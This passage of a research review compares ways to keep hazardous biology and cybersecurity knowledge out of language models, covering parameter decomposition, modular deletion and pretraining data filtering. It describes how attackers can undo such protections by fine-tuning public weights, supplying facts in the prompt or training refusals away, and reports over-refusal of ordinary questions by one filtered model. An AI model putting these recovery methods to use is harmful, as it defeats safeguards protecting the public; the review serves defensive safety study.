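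Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They found six subcomponents in one matrix that respond to the start of an emoticon, such as a colon, and changed the output of one so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, `:o`. For comparison, they fine-tuned small add-on matrices to do the same. After training on ten examples, the add-ons disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, the add-ons disturbed both less than the manual edit did. The researchers call the experiment very preliminary and say they picked an unusually favourable case.

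### Reaching an eight-billion-parameter model

A different group has since applied parameter decomposition to larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that VPD scales badly because it evaluates a weight matrix largely by the model's final output, many layers later. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), trains the components to reproduce the output of the matrix itself. It also pairs each component with a feature like those of a sparse autoencoder and turns the component on only when that feature is active.

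Cao and colleagues tested one matrix from each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, which has eight billion parameters. To measure readability, they asked a language model, acting as judge, to pick the odd one out of five passages, four on which a component was active and one from another component. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. On Qwen, the judge was right 57% of the time for ASPD and 22% for VPD. VPD might have scored higher if its own developers had chosen the settings. But its scores on the larger models stayed close to chance even when the team tried stricter definitions of when a component is active.

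They then edited Qwen's weights by deleting the components with the strongest influence on a chosen feature, and compared the change in that feature with the change in others. ASPD's edits were 6.7 times as selective as deleting the same number of random components, while VPD's were no more selective than random deletion. The edits also changed other features. None of them targeted a body of knowledge, and the experiments didn't test whether such knowledge could return.

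Cao and colleagues decomposed only GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. They split all 72 of its attention and MLP matrices into a total of 442,368 components, which they used to trace the circuit that completes sentences such as the one about Mary and John. Removing one pair of components suppressed an attention pattern that the circuit depends on. They also traced a step closer to factual knowledge, in which a component that responds to names such as NBC, ABC and Fox feeds another that responds to news in general.

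ASPD gives up VPD's tests with random and adversarial ablations to reach this scale. Those tests were meant to show that the components match what the model computes. Cao and colleagues dropped them because the tests had mixed or harmful effects on the measured scores. The edits provide some evidence of such a match for ASPD, but an inspector looking for hidden virology would want the stricter tests too.

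### Who would read the circuits?

Even a perfect decomposition would take people a long time to read. OpenAI's team spent about a day on each of the three circuits it explained by hand. At that rate, one person would need about 40 working years to explain ten thousand facts if each fact had its own circuit. Gao and colleagues expect that complex behaviour in capable models would produce extremely large circuits, and that people would need automated tools to understand them. They also acknowledge that some behaviour may have no simple description.

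In the best test of such tools so far, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found reliable descriptions for 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model. With up to 100 candidate descriptions per weight, a model with 50 million nonzero weights would need up to five billion candidates. At the same success rate, more than 42 million of its weights would still have no reliable description.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to use their method on frontier models once researchers find a good way to decompose dense weights, which would give the method fewer and perhaps simpler parts to describe. But automatic labels can still be wrong. The language model that labeled Bushnaq and colleagues' subcomponents missed that two of them respond mainly to a token's position near the start of a text.

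Labelling the parts also doesn't explain how they work together. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how their model predicts the closing bracket in the expression `< u , v >`. With all other subcomponents turned off, 14 were enough to predict it correctly. The same 14 failed completely when an adversary could turn some of the others partly back on. A graph built to withstand the adversary had 162 subcomponents for a similar prediction, the bracket after `u` alone. That graph shows only which parts influence which others, and it can't be used to calculate the model's answer.

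### The largest models tested so far

Researchers have applied some readable methods to very large models, but only to a small part of each. Bushnaq and colleagues mention a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features for a single layer of GPT-4. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced that layer, GPT-4 predicted only as well as it had after about 10% of its training. GPT-2 small is the largest model in which any of these decomposition methods has covered all the attention and MLP layers. Developers have applied modular designs to larger models because these designs need only a part that can be removed without understanding how it works.

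| Type | Approach | Largest model | What researchers did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Weight-sparse training | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Traced circuits for simple Python tasks |
| Readable | Bridges | Four-layer dense model | Steered two predictions |
| Readable | VPD, nearly whole model | 67 million parameters | Changed how it completes emoticons |
| Readable | ASPD, nearly whole model | GPT-2 small, 124 million | Traced a known circuit and disrupted part of it |
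| Readable | ASPD, one matrix | Qwen-3-8B, 8 billion | Deleted components linked to chosen features |
| Readable | Sparse autoencoder, one layer | GPT-4, size undisclosed | Reconstructed activations |
| Readable | Sparse autoencoder, for removal | Gemma 2 9B, 9 billion | Tried to remove topics |
| Readable at the last step | Steerling | 8 billion | Amplified and suppressed named concepts |
| Partly readable | Monet | About 4 billion | Compared its general ability with an ordinary model's |
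| Modular | GRAM | 5 billion | Removed three domains |
| Modular | Gradient routing in later training | 32 billion | Confined and removed unwanted behaviour |
| Modular | REX | 35 billion | Deleted added experts, then suppressed remaining knowledge |

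## Is deleting knowledge better than never teaching it?

GRAM and REX teach a model a subject and then delete the part meant to hold it. A developer training a new model could instead filter the subject out of the training text. Data filtering has so far been the standard for judging removal, but it is also the main alternative to deletion, and it is much simpler. For a single public version of a new model, the evidence favours filtering. Deletion is more useful to a developer who needs several versions, can't label the training text reliably or has already trained the model. Both can also remove useful knowledge of neighbouring subjects, and neither is likely to stop a model from using dangerous facts supplied in its prompt.

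### How well filtering works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers in the WMDP biology collection to produce a blocklist of 6,178 terms. The strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a short final phase. The weak filter was the same in the main phase, but in the final phase a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and let about half of them back in.

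Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the usual WMDP biology questions right, so O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with two stricter tests. One keeps the multiple-choice format but leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other hides the options from the model and compares the probability it assigns to each answer. The table gives percentages of correct answers, with general ability averaged over MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

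| Training text | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden, but had at least half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing when the options were shown.

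O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the knowledge would return by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from the WMDP biology collection, which includes papers that the question writers had used. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles hidden states on forget data. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, whereas harmless fine-tuning had sharply raised the biology scores of the REX models. The REX models were much larger and had far more knowledge to recover, so the two results are not directly comparable. They do fit the idea that harmless training can't uncover knowledge a model never had.

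A study by Anthropic staff, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller effect from removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At a model size the paper describes only as "medium", filtering lowered the WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%. The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing to begin with, and filtering removed a third of that margin. Scores on MMLU, prose and code did not fall significantly. Chen and colleagues left testing resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

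Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show much dangerous knowledge, so the researchers removed medicine and tried to keep biology. They used sparse autoencoder features to label the medical tokens in a sample of text, trained a small classifier on those labels, and ran it over the full training text. In the stricter version, a blank marker replaces each medical token.

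An unfiltered model matched the largest token-filtered model at predicting medical text with only about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Its performance dropped slightly in biology and not noticeably in other subjects.

Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning results are less encouraging for document filtering than those of O'Brien and colleagues. To recover fully, the largest token-filtered model needed 13 times as much medical text as a model treated with RMU, but the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues instead measured whether scores stayed low within a fixed amount of fine-tuning. They also made their filter broad, while Rathi and Radford set theirs to balance missed medical text against harmless text removed by mistake. Developers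 therefore can't assume that every filter will give the resistance seen in *Deep Ignorance*.

### The cost of several versions

The most thorough filter that O'Brien and colleagues tried increased training compute by only 0.83%. Training a separate model for each version takes much more compute, and GRAM avoids this.

A developer who wants only a public version of a model and a full version for authorised users has cheaper options. Rathi and Radford suggest training on filtered text first and adding the removed material afterwards, which they expect to be affordable for a developer but expensive for an attacker. However, an attacker with the public weights and the same text would pay about as much as the developer, so the approach works only if attackers lack the text or the computing power.

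O'Brien and colleagues think the text for an attack would be harder to get than the computing power. Their attack took about 17 hours on two graphics chips, and anyone able to run the first hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. But WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and questions. O'Brien and colleagues infer that a good set of attack data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help, though they acknowledge that nobody has measured how the quality of such data affects the attack.

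They also suggest a way to serve authorised users without a second model. A company that controls access could let trusted users connect the filtered model to a database of restricted papers, since the model can still use what it reads.

Deletion lets developers keep a full version of the model, though it performs slightly worse. After the same fine-tuning, the REX models with their added experts in place scored 2.3 to 6.0 points lower on WMDP than the original models. REX also works on existing models, whereas filtering the training data requires training a new one.

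### Mislabelled text

Rathi and Radford tested how sensitive filtering is to errors by randomly flipping some of their classifier's labels. The classifier already disagreed with the sparse autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. A small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and further increases had less and less effect. Lowering the classifier's threshold so that it removed more text restored much of filtering's effectiveness in larger models, but those models also did worse on everything else.

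Gradient routing handles missing labels better than filtering does, as GRAM showed when half of them were missing. This advantage matters more when dangerous text is hard to recognise. The biology blocklist missed only about 2% of the hazardous documents in tests, but it did so by flagging a lot of harmless text. In a test that included web pages, more than half of the flagged documents were harmless. Filtering discards all of that text, yet general scores barely fell. A developer who accepts losing that much harmless text will seldom have close to half the labels missing.

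A classifier that does well in tests can still make a poor filter. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on documents written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, scored highest, with 0.96 on a scale that combines how much harmful text a classifier catches with how often it is right. A smaller, fine-tuned model scored 0.94. They then filtered real training text with the smaller model first and Claude as a second check. A model trained on the filtered text showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered text, and they suspect this is because real documents differ from the synthetic ones. The smaller model worked better alone, but they could find this out only by training models on the filtered text and testing them.

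### What an auditor can inspect

With access to filtered training text, an auditor can search it for any virus or technique, run a different classifier over it, or have experts review a sample. These checks don't require guessing which question would draw the knowledge out of the model. Reading the training text would reveal much less about a GRAM model, because that text contains virology by design and the core learns from some of it. An auditor has to test what knowledge remains after the module is removed.

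Outsiders rarely see the text used in pretraining. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about this stage of training, partly because of competition and copyright risks. OpenAI has stated that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from its open-weight model's training data. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned filtering gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Safety can also be a reason for secrecy, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld their own dataset of filtered pretraining data out of caution.

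An auditor who gets the training text must also establish that the developer trained the model on that text and nothing else. Thudi and colleagues showed why the weights alone can't prove this. Even if a search of the text finds nothing, the model may still have learned the fact, because a search can miss unexpected phrasing. Filtering therefore adds a useful check, but a filtered model needs the same relearning tests as one that had knowledge deleted.

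### Useful knowledge beside dangerous knowledge

Both approaches require someone to separate dangerous knowledge from closely related knowledge. In the REX experiments, removal disproportionately affected related subjects. Jin and colleagues split the MMLU questions into subjects close to the removed one and all the others. When REX removes hazardous biology, ten biology and health subjects account for 57% to 75% of the total loss, although they make up 15% of the questions. When it removes cybersecurity, four computer-science subjects account for 27% to 46% of the loss, although they make up 3% of the questions.

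The next table gives accuracy in the original model, after deletion and cleanup, and in the public version after post-training.

| Model and subject removed | Neighbouring subjects | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 86.9 → 66.9 → 72.8 | 81.7 → 79.0 → 79.7 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 88.7 → 68.2 → 76.8 | 84.4 → 83.2 → 83.5 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 81.5 → 59.8 → 66.5 | 73.1 → 70.3 → 71.2 |
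| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 81.8 → 58.5 → 65.3 | 82.5 → 81.4 → 81.8 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 87.4 → 72.1 → 77.4 | 85.0 → 84.4 → 84.2 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 69.7 → 47.3 → 59.2 | 74.5 → 72.7 → 73.8 |

The overall MMLU score fell only slightly, but scores in biology and health fell by about 20 points. That loss would matter to a doctor or a student, and post-training recovered less than half of it.

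Some of the loss may come from the choice of training text. Jin and colleagues used research papers as hazardous text and educational web pages as general text, so REX may have learned to send specialised biology of any kind to the experts it later deleted. Including more harmless biology papers in the general text might have better protected neighbouring subjects, but it could not have protected facts that both dangerous and useful work need.

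Filtering raises the same problem when developers choose which text to discard. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary chemistry and biology suffered most when their filter was too aggressive. Filtering tokens reduces the accidental losses, because the filter no longer discards an entire article on farming over a sentence about vaccines. For the same reduction in medical ability, Rathi and Radford's token filter did less harm to biology than their document filter.

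### Working out what is missing

A model might recover a missing fact by combining others that remain. Ghosal and colleagues saw this when a model trained without a Wikipedia article could still answer some questions about it. Rathi and Radford's results may be further evidence. In the milder version of their method, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. They warned that a model might infer something about those tokens from the surrounding text. At 1.8 billion parameters, models trained this way needed only about a quarter as much fine-tuning to recover medical knowledge as models given blank markers instead.

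A model can also learn more from text that slips past a filter than the amount of text would suggest. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 acquired some basic French although its training documents were in English, apparently from occasional French phrases in them. They worry that very capable models might learn a dangerous subject from a few missed examples. So far, however, they have found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, and GRAM showed a similar trend up to five billion parameters. Frontier models are much larger, so the trend could still reverse at their scale.

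The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* also scored above chance on multiple-choice biology questions. They may have been reasoning from general biology or exploiting clues in the wording. An experiment with false information makes the second explanation more plausible. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite the hazardous papers with incorrect facts and mixed the results into the final phase of training, hoping to make the knowledge harder to restore. Instead, the false papers often raised the filtered model's score. The researchers suspect that biology-sounding text helped the model pick plausible answers without teaching it any facts.

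How much a model can infer depends on the subject. It may be able to use general principles to predict how a virus behaves, but it can't use them to work out which mutation a particular laboratory observed. Independent facts like this are the easiest to keep out of a model and, as Deeb and Roger found, the easiest to test for.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

A user can also supply the missing facts directly, or a search tool can find them. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models did well, but models with circuit breaking still did badly because the method disrupts how they process the subject. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best protection across the attacks they tried, but fine-tuning the models and then supplying the abstracts defeated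 every defence.

The test shows that filtered models can read about the subject, but it is weaker evidence of how much they could help an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the abstract, so the model did nothing that a person couldn't do alone. They make a similar point about search tools, which people can use themselves. A model would be more worrying if it could read fifty papers, identify what they leave out and turn them into a workable plan. Doing so depends on general reasoning, which neither filtering nor deletion is meant to remove.

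A company that controls access to its model can add other safeguards. Rathi and Radford point out that a model without the knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length, which gives a monitoring system more text to check. They also found that such a model can still learn to refuse. After the same refusal training, their strictest token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without a noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. But the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Once the weights are public, an attacker can train the model to stop refusing, and it will still use whatever facts the attacker supplies.

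### Skills that may have no separate part

Some dangerous abilities may not depend on special facts. To find a flaw in a program, for example, a model has to follow what the code does and notice where it departs from what the programmer intended, which is the same skill it needs to fix bugs. An undiscovered flaw appears in no training document, so developers can't filter it out of the data or delete it from the model. Anthropic acknowledges that some capabilities with both good and harmful uses may be too entangled with general knowledge for filtering or GRAM to separate cleanly.

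O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for broad tendencies such as producing toxic language, which a model can show without knowing anything in particular. Finding flaws in code is a skill rather than a tendency, but it also draws on a large share of the training text, namely most of what a model reads about programming.

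The best reply is that attackers usually need more than this general skill. They may also need to know how an established technique works, which tools to use and how to turn a flaw into a working attack. If the model lacks this knowledge, attackers have to find it elsewhere and supply it, which takes time and some expertise. Removal would then make misuse harder, though not impossible.

The REX results on cybersecurity give this reply some support. The public versions of the three models kept only 7% to 35% of their original margin over guessing on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, but 71% to 84% of their margin on computer-science subjects. Specialised knowledge therefore seems at least partly separable from other computing knowledge. However, most of this separation came from suppression, because relocating and deleting experts had lowered the cybersecurity scores by only 3 to 14 points before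 the RMU cleanup. Harmless fine-tuning then reversed some of the suppression, so an attacker can undo part of the protection without training on dangerous material.

These results cannot settle the argument about general skill. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions, and Jin and colleagues did not test whether their models could still write or analyse code. The GRAM experiments measured only how well models predicted cybersecurity text. A model that fails WMDP but keeps most of its computer science knowledge might still find a flaw in a program that a user pastes into the prompt, and neither study included such a test.
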